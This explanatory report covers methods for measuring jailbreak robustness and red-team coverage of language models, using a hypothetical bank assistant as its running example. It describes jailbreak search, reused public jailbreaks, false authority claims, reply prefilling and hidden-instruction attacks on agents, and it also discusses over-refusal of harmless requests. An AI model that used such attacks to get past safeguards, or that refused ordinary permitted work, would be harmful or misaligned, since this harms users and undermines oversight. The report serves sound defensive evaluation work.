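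A security team might instead ask whether breaking the system costs more than the expected attacker will spend. FAR.AI measures robustness this way, in dollars. But attackers can share the cost. Someone who spends $14,000 finding a jailbreak can recover the money by selling it to 1,000 people for $14 each.

Finally, a developer can ask how much the system adds to the help already available. Anthropic applies this standard to software vulnerabilities. It tries to stop Claude Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, but allows it to find the rest, because defenders gain more from knowing about them than attackers do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes one way to measure the added help, in which novices attempt a simulated task with and without access to a model. If 10% of them complete it without the model and 15% with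 it, a third of the successes in the second group are due to the model, so *u* in the formula is about one third.

This standard depends on the choice of baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) compares fixed baselines with ones that move as new tools come out, and warns that moving baselines may allow "risk creep". Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% more helpful to attackers than the best one already on the market. After seven releases at that limit, attackers would have nearly twice the help they started with, even though every developer followed the rule.

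It can also be easy to overestimate the help attackers already have. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model, which anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. Attackers can already get help from the open model, but a closed model's failures still matter if its answers are better. A stronger model that helps in 5% of attempts could be more useful to a skilled attacker than a weaker one that helps in 44%.

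No single standard works for all of the bank's 40 goals. The bank could reasonably set a maximum failure rate for ordinary fraud, ignore help that anyone can find online in a minute, and treat any reproducible attack as unacceptable for a few goals, such as getting the model to reveal another customer's data.

### What FAR.AI's dollar figures measure

In July 2026, FAR.AI published estimates of what it costs to break four leading models. It reported breaking xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but it did not break Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

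Timm and colleagues began with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced red-teamer built another 500 by hand. They tried each one on eight forbidden requests in each of five domains. If a jailbreak worked on at least half the requests in a domain, they tested it on 24 more, and if it passed again, on the domain's full set of 72. They called it universal if it worked on at least 75% of that set.

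The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of $278 each. But an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 could be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding a single reliable one, either by running a cheap screen on each candidate first or by testing every candidate in full.

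| Model | Spend per jailbreak found, all domains | Cost of one, with screening | Cost of one, without screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102 to $206 | $719 to $954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307 to $581 | $1,900 to $6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |

The ranges for Grok and Gemini cover four of the five domains, because the random search found no universal jailbreak for any model in biology. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore incorrectly states that $58 was enough to break Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. The method also affects which domain looks weakest. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain to break in the post, at $24, but its most expensive in the estimates with screening, at $206. The ranking of the models is much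 more stable than the dollar amounts.

#### What "held" means

The $14,200 is an estimate based on the rule of three, not a budget that FAR.AI spent without success. None of the 1,000 random jailbreaks was universal, so with 95% confidence no more than about three in 1,000 jailbreaks of this kind are. An attacker would therefore have to try at least 330 or so on average to find one, at an estimated cost of $14,200.

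Because this is an average, a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three in 1,000 were universal, an attacker would have about a one-in-four chance of finding one among the first 100, for less than a third of the money. The limit also depends more on the size of the search than on the strength of the model. Grok 4.5's limit in biology is $14,200, the same as Claude Fable 5's in every domain, so we can't tell from it which model is harder to break in biology.

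The automated judge's errors made "held" an easier result to achieve. Timm and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 600 replies and found that it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the other replies as successes. With those error rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75% on average. In biology, where the judge missed a third of real successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67%. The misses must be less evenly spread than this calculation assumes, because expert-built jailbreaks passed 75% in biology ten times on an earlier model, Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks in the random search is weak evidence of safety.

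Timm and colleagues argue that these misses don't affect the comparison between models, and the miss rates for Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were indeed similar. They couldn't measure a miss rate for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models because the 200 replies they checked, from older models, included no real successes. That also suggests successes against those models were rare.

#### What the cost leaves out

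The estimates include only the price of sending requests to the model, not the attacker's time or the cost of replacing closed accounts. They also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Breaking Grok 4.5 would therefore cost more than $58 for someone starting from scratch.

Other omissions make the models look safer than they are. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because they are expensive, but say they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. They also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, yet the automated search in Franco's study got harmful answers from it in 8.52% of attempts. Both results can be true because an attack can succeed on some requests without producing a jailbreak that works on most of them.

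FAR.AI also did not check whether the instructions it obtained were correct. Its results show how easily a model's safeguards fail, but an attacker could get less real help than those results suggest. However, Timm and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks no longer make the answers of highly capable models much worse.

Even if $14,200 were exact, it would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded criminal group, so an operator should compare it with the attacker budget in its threat model. The figures are also dated, since Gray Swan tested two newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

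### Why one jailbreak can outweigh a low average

Suppose testers try 10,000 different jailbreaks once each. One of them works on 90% of goals and the others never work. The average success rate is then about 0.009%, which looks excellent. If attackers chose jailbreaks the way the testers did, 100,000 hostile attempts a day would produce nine successes. But attackers copy what works, so once the working jailbreak is public, the same number of attempts could produce 90,000 successes a day until the developer blocks it.

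An attack's reliability matters most when the attacker needs many answers. Suppose a project requires help with 20 separate steps. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, getting all 20 answers would take about 20,000 attempts on average, which gives the developer many chances to notice. With a jailbreak that works 75% of the time on any step, it would take about 27 attempts. A jailbreak that works every time, but only for one step, leaves the attacker with 19 steps still to solve.

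The skill a jailbreak requires affects how many people can use it. In FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5, 77% of the jailbreaks an expert put together were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. An expert who can pick the right components would therefore need very few tries, and anyone could then copy and paste the result.

Once a jailbreak is published, attackers don't have to search for one. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attackers succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts in every domain tested. The bank's testers should therefore begin with the jailbreak already circulating for the similar product. If it works on the assistant, customers could be using it the same day, regardless of the average over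 400 attempts.

### Grading how severe a jailbreak is

Security teams have long graded software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps them decide what to fix first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar system for jailbreaks. The proposed system grades jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how wide their scope is and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

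Anthropic had published an early draft of its own scale for cyber jailbreaks in July. It covers similar ground with four scores:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- *Breadth* is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
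- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, gets zero.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Reviewers can raise the final level but can't lower it. They might raise it if, for example, a narrow and unreliable jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in software that millions of people use.

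Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain and the severity level would both have been high. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the level is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it. Since the same model behavior can receive different levels at different times, a severity grade needs to include the date it applies to.

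When the scores are added up, a jailbreak that is hard to find but gives a large capability gain can get the same total as a mediocre one that is already public. The developer has to block the public one immediately, while the hard-to-find one may justify months of work on the model itself. A report should therefore give the separate scores as well as the level.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, another scoring scheme modelled on CVSS, also considers how many models and vendors a jailbreak affects and how easily someone can adapt it to a new purpose. The number of models matters more to a government or a software supplier than to the bank, which has only one assistant to protect, though a high number may mean that many people already know the technique.

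Agreed scales would also help outside testers, who often can't tell how developers grade their reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), complain that AI companies dispute the severity of reported jailbreaks and decide on their own when to update safeguards. They want companies to publish their grading rules. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to these companies, so the complaint is based on experience but comes from a party to the dispute.

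Grading could reverse the order of the bank's findings. Suppose the goal that testers achieved six times was a template for a dishonest complaint letter, which anyone can find online, and the goal they achieved once was a detailed account of how the bank's fraud checks work. The letter accounts for two thirds of the nine successes but provides almost no capability gain. The account of the fraud checks gives fraudsters something they couldn't get elsewhere, so the bank should fix that failure first.

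### The cost of refusing too much

An assistant that refuses every request has a failure rate of zero but is useless. A low failure rate can therefore come from good judgment or from excessive caution, and testers can't tell which unless they also send harmless requests. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark on national security and public safety, calls for safeguards that resist misuse without making the model less useful. Oathout and colleagues count refusing a legitimate request as a failure, and point out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders.

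Developers can reduce one kind of mistake by accepting more of the other. Anthropic, for example, gave Fable 5's classifiers a wider safety margin than its earlier models had, so they block more requests that are probably harmless. This lets fewer dangerous requests through, but more programmers and security staff have legitimate requests refused.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched its Safety Index on December 1 with *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index gives each model one score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones about the same kinds of harm. The score is a weighted average of the two rates, with more weight on refusing harmful requests. The index combines four public evaluations, one of them based on *FORTRESS*, with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques.

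The weighting affects which model looks best. Suppose model A refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90% and answers 92%. In a weighted average that counts refusals twice as much as answers, A scores 89.3 and B scores 90.7. If refusals count four times as much, A scores 93.2 and B scores 90.4. The bank might want B for general customer service, and a laboratory supplier might want A. Neither can choose from the combined score alone, so a report should give both rates.

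The index is also deliberately narrow. It covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and leaves out areas such as bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right answer depends on judgment or context. Excessive refusals should be easiest to avoid in such clear cases. Much of what the bank worries about is less clear, because an honest customer and a fraudster may both ask why a payment was blocked.

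Harmless requests usually far outnumber hostile ones, so a small rise in wrongful refusals can affect many people. Suppose the bank's assistant gets 20,000 harmless requests a day as well as the 200 hostile attempts. A new filter would cut the failure rate from 2.25% to 1.25%, preventing two successful attacks a day, but would raise wrongful refusals from 1% to 3%, turning away 400 more customers. At $200 per successful attack, the filter saves $400 a day, so it's worth having only if each wrongful refusal costs the bank less than a dollar. The filter would clearly be worth having if the two attacks would otherwise have obtained serious help with a weapon.

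The bank's testers could measure wrongful refusals by pairing each of their 40 forbidden goals with a harmless request on the same subject. For the goal of opening an account under a false name, the harmless request might be a question about changing the name on an account after a wedding. The testers should send these requests from new accounts that they haven't used for the attacks.

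## How is coverage measured and reported?

All of the bank's figures so far describe the attacks that its four testers chose to try. If nobody wrote to the assistant in Polish, the 400 attempts can't show whether a Polish-speaking fraudster would get further. A report therefore has to state its coverage, meaning what the team tested and how heavily. The main dimensions are:

- *Harm category*, such as identity fraud or money laundering.
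- *Kind of attack*, such as fixed templates, persuasion or hidden instructions.
- *Language*, including mixtures of languages.
- *Number of turns*, from a single message to a long conversation.
- *Input type*, such as text, images, speech or files.
- *Tools*, meaning what the assistant can read or do outside the conversation.
- *System configuration*, including the version, system prompt, filters and type of account.
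- *Attacker skill and access*, meaning what the testers know and whether they can see or change more than a customer can.

According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), most testing still uses only English, and most AI experts overlook insiders. At the bank, an insider might be an employee who has read the system prompt.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) suggests how much an English-only test can miss. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, asked 54 experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, in English and in a regional language. Annotators accepted 1,335 replies as biased, and 69.4% of those came from prompts in the regional languages, which an English-only test would not have included. This figure is a share of the biased replies, not the rate at which prompts produced them, so it depends on how many prompts the experts sent in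 each language. IMDA notes that the experts' language skills also influenced it.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the risks a red team covers depend partly on the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. Scoring can also affect coverage. IMDA's scoring system encouraged single-message prompts because they are easier to turn into benchmarks later. Of the successful attempts, 86.1% took a single message, but we can't tell how much of that was due to the models and how much to the scoring.

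### A table that shows the gaps

The simplest way to report coverage is a table of harms against kinds of attack. Suppose the bank's log breaks down as follows, with each cell showing successes out of attempts.

| Harm | Fixed templates | Persuasion | Adaptive conversation | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest letters | 0 of 50 | 0 of 30 | 8 of 40 | Not tested |
| Identity fraud | 0 of 50 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 20 | Not tested |
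| Money laundering | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Details of fraud checks | 0 of 20 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 10 | Not tested |
| Other customers' data | 0 of 40 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

If a report listed only failures, readers couldn't tell the ten tested cells without failures from the eight untested ones. If attempts were independent, 60 without a failure put an upper limit of about 5% on the attack success rate, and ten put it at 26%. With no attempts, the rate could be anything up to 100%. If the assistant can't read files or web pages, the last column should be marked "not applicable" instead.

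The table also shows that the testers divided their time poorly. The bank regards any reproducible leak of another customer's data as unacceptable, yet the testers made the fewest attempts to cause one, all with ready-made templates. They spent nearly a third of the week on dishonest letters, perhaps because they were making progress there.

A table like this can show only two dimensions, so the rest belong in a note underneath. The bank could write there that every attempt was made in English text, from an ordinary customer account, by testers with no fraud experience. The note should also give the number of campaigns in each cell.

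Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) names the number of combinations of risks, attack methods and tool environments as a major obstacle to testing agents. The bank's table has 20 cells, but covering two languages, short and long conversations, and text and image inputs would raise that to 160, and 400 attempts would allow two or three per cell.

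Software testers often settle for covering every pair of values instead. Twenty well-chosen combinations are enough to include every harm with every attack, every attack in both languages, both languages at both lengths, and so on. The bank could then make 20 attempts at each combination. This design can miss a failure that occurs only when three values combine, such as a certain harm, in Polish, late in a long conversation.

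### Weighting the cells

The bank's testers tried something in 12 of the 20 cells, but "60% coverage" would be a poor summary because some cells matter far more than others. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes a better measure for machine learning systems in general. It adds up the probability, in real use, of every situation with fewer than *τ* observations. A second version also weights each situation by how bad a failure there would be.

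To use this measure, the bank would first choose *τ*, say 20 attempts. The eight untested cells and the one with ten attempts fall short. If the bank's fraud investigators estimate that 45% of hostile messages would fall into those nine cells, the blind spot is 45%. The estimate may be rough, but making it requires the team to consider what attackers will do.

The result depends heavily on how finely the team divides the situations. Pal and colleagues tried their measure on data from wearable motion sensors. When they split 14 activities into 78 combinations of activity, sensor tilt and intensity, the blind spot grew, although the data were the same. With an even finer division, about 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five observations. A red team could improve its coverage score by merging situations, so it should settle on how to divide them before testing.

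### Why a full set of ticks is weaker than it looks

Many teams report coverage by ticking each category they have tested in a published taxonomy, such as the list of harms in the MLCommons benchmark. Under this method, every row of the bank's table would get a tick, including the row for customer data.

Ticks can also mean different things. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, count a category as covered once at least one prompt has produced a failure in it that scores above a threshold. If *k* is the number of categories, *V* is the failure score and *τⱼ* is the threshold for category *j*, then

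coverage = (number of categories in which the highest *V* exceeds *τⱼ*) / *k*

A category counts as covered after one successful attack, however narrow. A model that resisted every attack would therefore have zero coverage, even after a million attempts. This definition suits an automated search because it directs the search towards categories not yet broken, but it is wrong for a robustness report, whose readers will take coverage to mean what the team tried.

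Categories also differ in breadth. "Fraud" includes hundreds of schemes, while "revealing the system prompt" is nearly a single goal, yet each counts as one category. The number of categories mostly reflects how people chose to sort things. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) compares published lists of language model errors. One list has 17 categories for at least 10,000 failures, and another has 15 to 20 for about 300,000 mathematical errors.

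Finally, a taxonomy lists only risks that somebody has already thought of. Before IMDA's challenge, experts from each country chose the kinds of bias that mattered most there. India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance. Neither was among the nine headings in the shared table, so a test that covered all nine would have missed both. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Nvidia's framework only 10% for how it uses red-team findings, because the framework covers only risks that the company had specified in advance. The paper recommends open-ended testing, with new risk analysis whenever that testing finds something unexpected.

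Narrow lists can also limit what testers check. In *Organization Matters* (2025), interviewees described teams that worked from lists of sensitive keywords and so could check only whether the system produced those words. An assistant could pass such a test while explaining a fraud in words that weren't on the list.

### Variety of prompts and variety of failures

Researchers have tried to measure coverage by how varied the prompts or failures are, without using a list of harms. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) argues that human testers converge on similar patterns and that attacking models keep generating similar prompts. To increase variety, its search sorts attacks into a grid by features such as strategy, and keeps good attacks from different parts of the grid instead of refining the single best one. The four models in the study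 had quite different weaknesses under the same search budget, so good coverage of one model's weaknesses may not carry over to another's.

Wei and colleagues required variety in their search. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, their program found 47 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 for human experts and 18 for fixed templates with the same evaluation budget. By removing parts of the program, they found that the diversity requirement kept it from repeating one template and the coverage requirement kept it from neglecting whole categories. The comparison with human experts depends on what counts as a separate vulnerability, since a program that produces many variants gets a higher total if each variant is counted separately.

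The variety of prompts measures the testers' effort, but it can mislead. Two messages that hide the same request in different codes share hardly any words, though one filter might stop both, and changing a single word in a message might exploit a different weakness. The variety of failures is closer to what the bank wants to know, but it depends on the model as well as the testers, because testers find few failures to compare in a robust one.

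*ProbeLLM* (2026), a study of ordinary errors rather than attacks, groups similar failures into clusters. Models with higher error rates had more clusters, with a correlation of 0.86, and *ProbeLLM* takes this as a sign that the number of clusters measures how diverse the failures are. But having more failures to group would by itself tend to produce more clusters, so comparing the same number of failures from each model would be fairer.

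*The Architecture of Errors* suggests plotting a discovery curve, which avoids this problem. The analyst repeatedly draws random subsets of the failures and plots the number of types in each subset against its size. Suppose two teams each log 300 failures of 12 types. If one team's curve is flat after 100 failures and the other's is still rising at 300, the second team probably has more left to find. The bank has only nine failures, too few for a useful curve.

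### Test prompts and real messages

Good coverage of a test set is of little use if the test set doesn't resemble the inputs the system will receive. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from a large collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured the similarity of the texts both by shared words and by a neural network's representation of their meaning.

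| Average similarity | Shared words | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Within the test sets | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Between the test sets and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The test prompts were therefore more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Part of this gap is expected because harmful requests share a subject, while real users ask about everything from cooking to code. Almost any specialised set would look different from such a mixture. By two other measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so a good result on one can't replace testing on the other.

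The queries also came from ordinary use, so, as Kaur points out, the comparison shows only that the test sets don't represent ordinary traffic. The test sets might still be close to what real attackers send, which is what their designers intended. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks. Kaur knows of no public one and thinks building one should come before making the existing test sets bigger.

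Even a very large test can miss failures if its prompts differ from those the system receives in use. Suppose 99.9% of a team's test prompts are in English, and the system fails only on Polish prompts. The team could run hundreds of prompts without finding a failure, while a bank whose customers mostly write in Polish would see failures often.

The bank is better placed than most researchers to check its coverage against real traffic because it has its own chat logs. It could sample messages that its filters blocked, sort them by harm and kind of attack, and compare the result with its coverage table. The sample would leave out attacks that the filters missed, so it should also include conversations linked to confirmed fraud. Kaur's reporting template includes this kind of comparison for each part of real traffic. It also includes how consistently the system responds when testers reword a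 request, and how often attacks succeed from families that the team had held back.

### Good–Turing estimation

A coverage table shows the gaps a team knows about. Statistical methods can also estimate how much remains unfound in the areas the team searched. One such method came out of codebreaking at Bletchley Park. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing.

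Suppose testers make 200 attempts and sort the successful ones into types of failure, and five types appear exactly once. If *f*₁ is the number of types seen once and *n* is the number of attempts, the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new type is

*f*₁ / *n* = 5 / 200 = 2.5%

To see why, consider one attempt in the log. Its result would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199 if its type appears nowhere else, which is true of five of the 200 attempts. If the next attempt is like the earlier ones, it has about the same chance of being new, 5 in 200, so the team should expect to make about 40 more attempts to find another type.

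A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many types remain unseen. It is roughly *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If five types appeared once and two appeared twice, the estimate is 25/4, or about six unseen types.

Ecologists have methods for estimating how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied them to fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. The paper treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the software as its species. In one example, a fuzzer ran on an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was below 1 in a million. No input had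 caused a crash, so any crash the fuzzer could still trigger had to be on an unseen path. The estimate was therefore also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash.

With only 200 attempts, the estimate is much less precise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which applies Good–Turing to a model's false statements about rare facts, cites a general bound on the estimate's error. For 200 independent samples, the bound is about 36 percentage points at 95% confidence. This is a worst case, and chance variation in a count of five suggests a range more like 1% to 6%. Reducing the bound to 2.5 points would take about 41,000 attempts, which Böhme's fuzzer could make in half a minute.

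### When testers don't sample at random

Good–Turing assumes that the chance of finding each type stays the same throughout the test, an assumption red-teamers deliberately break. The estimate falls when a tester keeps using the same weakness, turning a type seen once into one seen six times, and rises when a tester moves on after each success, leaving every type at one. IMDA rewarded prompts that were unique and non-repetitive, so its log would probably have unusually many types seen once.

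The nine successes in the bank's log can suggest that the testers have found most types or missed most of them, depending on how an analyst defines a type. If each of the three broken goals is a type, the types have six, two and one successes, so only one type appeared once. The estimated chance of a new type is then 1/400, or 0.25%, and Chao1 estimates 0.5 unseen types. If a stricter analyst decides that all nine successes worked in different ways, the estimated chance rises to 2.25%, and the version of Chao1 for logs with no type seen twice, *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1)/2, gives 36 unseen types.

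The assumption of independence can fail even when no human chooses the inputs. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* tested Good–Turing on a million words of text and found it inaccurate, probably because words come in clumps.

Böhme's fuzzer also adapted, since it kept inputs that had reached new paths and made variations on them. The estimates were often badly wrong in the first few hours but improved as discoveries slowed down. On the image library, the count seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 paths just before the six-hour mark, but then rose sharply and reached 5,392 by the end of the week. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rain forests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. A red team might similarly discover a trick late in its testing that exposes a whole group of new failures.

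Böhme's estimates hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. For a red team, the equivalent is the attacks its members know how to make. Böhme also warns that the method doesn't apply to tools that design every input to follow a new path, and an expert who never repeats an idea works in much the same way.

### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Two red teams can estimate a model's total number of failures in the same way. Suppose team A finds 20 failures and team B, working separately, finds 15, 6 of which team A also found.

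1. Team B found six of team A's 20 failures, or 30%.
2. If team A's failures are typical, team B found about 30% of all the failures there are.
3. Team B found 15, so the total is about 15 / 0.30 = 50.
4. Together the teams found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different failures, which leaves about 21 unseen.

In general, the estimate is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*, where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two teams' totals and *m* is the overlap. It is very sensitive to *m*. If the teams had three failures in common, the estimate would be 100, and with nine it would be 33. A version that corrects for small samples, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, gives 47 for the original example, with a 95% range from 29, the number already found, to about 67.

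Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) report in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain in a document after several people have inspected it. They found plenty of research evaluating the method but called for more practical experience with it.

The simple formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a system has 100 failures. Ten are easy, and each team finds 90% of them. The other 90 are hard, and each team finds 10% of them. Each team then finds 18 failures on average, nine easy and nine hard. About eight easy failures and one hard one are on both lists, so *m* is nine and the estimate is 18 × 18 / 9 = 36. Together the teams have found 27 failures, so they estimate that nine remain, when the real number is 73.

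Experiments on software inspections show the same tendency. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) checked estimates against documents with 15 to 29 known defects. Most estimates were too low, and no version of the method was accurate enough to use with fewer than four inspectors. The recommended version, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others, was still typically 27% too low with three inspectors. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, 1995) also found that unmet assumptions led to underestimates.

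Some mistakes raise the estimate instead. If the two teams describe the same failure differently, nobody will count it as shared. In the original example, missing two of the six matches would raise the estimate from 50 to 75. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains that biologists have the same problem when errors in genetic samples create "ghost" animals that never turn up again. Matching is hard even for specialists. Böhme cites a study in which experts were right only 60% of the time about whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee.

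The teams also have to work independently on the same task. If both begin with the same jailbreak from the same forum, they will find many of the same failures and the estimate will be too low. If they divide the harms between them, they will find almost none of the same failures and the estimate will be far too high. If the supplier updates a filter between the two tests, some of team A's failures will no longer exist for team B to find.

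No one seems to have published either kind of estimate from a log of attacks on a language model, so there is no evidence of how well they work there. The bank could still try capture–recapture on part of its test. Each of the four testers would make five attempts at each of the same ten goals without sharing notes, and a fifth person would match up the failures without knowing who had found them. That would use 200 of the 400 attempts, greatly reducing the breadth of the test.

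The bank would have a good reason to keep testing if the estimate were high and the matching were sound. A low estimate would be a poor reason to stop, because the calculation can miss many hard failures when every tester finds the same easy ones. The estimate also wouldn't cover attacks that none of the four testers tried, so the eight cells marked "not tested" would not change.

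## What can a short test settle, and what does it miss?

A short test can prove that a system is weak but not that it is strong. If the bank's testers break the assistant in an hour, another month of testing won't change that result. If they fail to break it, a better or more patient attacker might still succeed.

FAR.AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026 shows how quickly a weak system can fail. The model refused every harmful request that FAR.AI sent plainly, so a team that tried nothing else would have given it a perfect score. *Security Stress Test* reports what happened when FAR.AI tried three simple attacks:

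| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for the previous model, unchanged | 100% | About 15 minutes | The user's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | About 45 minutes | The user's message and the system prompt |
| Text placed at the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | About 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the reply |

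A customer of the bank controls only the user's message, so only the public jailbreak would carry over directly to a chat window. It was also the quickest and most successful of the three attacks. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its usual ability in biology, chemistry and coding. But FAR.AI attacked the model through DeepSeek's own API, and an operator's filters might have stopped some of these attacks.

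In January 2025, researchers at the networking company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had got a similar result from an earlier model, DeepSeek R1, for less than $50. They picked 50 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests at random and ran an automated search for a jailbreak for each one. The search succeeded on all 50. It could try several messages for each request, so the 100% success rate is the share of requests for which it found a jailbreak, not the share of messages that worked. Fortune (2025) reported that the model had failed 50 common jailbreak prompts, but the 50 were the harmful requests, not the messages used to jailbreak the model. Cisco counted affirmative answers as successes, so the figure doesn't measure how useful the answers were.

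If an attack breaks 50 of 50 randomly chosen goals, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share it would break in the whole set is 93% or more. If it breaks none of the 50, the interval is 7% or less. An attacker with more skill or time than the testers can use the same attacks as well as new ones. Provided the judge was right, the measured success rate is therefore a minimum for that attacker, so the 93% bound still holds but the 7% bound may not.

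### How results change with effort

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 study by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested how well an AI agent resists hidden instructions. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to such attacks. The study shows how far the attack success rate can rise when testers stop relying on known attacks.

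The upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest of them succeeded in 11% of scenarios. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office. On office tasks they had held back, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank, so they didn't depend on details of the office. A team that only reran the old tests would have reported the improvement and missed the model's weakness to new attacks.

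CAISI also tested the effect of repeating attacks. Across five tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, so attacks must have failed consistently in some scenarios. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates differed greatly, so the average is a poor measure of the danger.

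In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The rate rose from as low as 1% to more than 95% for two defences that rely on extra wording in the prompt, and from 2% to 96% for one that relies on training. The most resistant of four filters let 71% of attacks through.

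On a subset of the scenarios, human attackers collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. But more than 500 people took part in the competition that supplied the human attacks, so this doesn't mean that any one of them would have succeeded every time.

A fraudster also couldn't expect to reach these rates in a week. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and their attacks on the filters used the filters' own confidence scores, which a chat user can't see. They wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard that would be. In their view, the best result a defence can get from testing is that the testers "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

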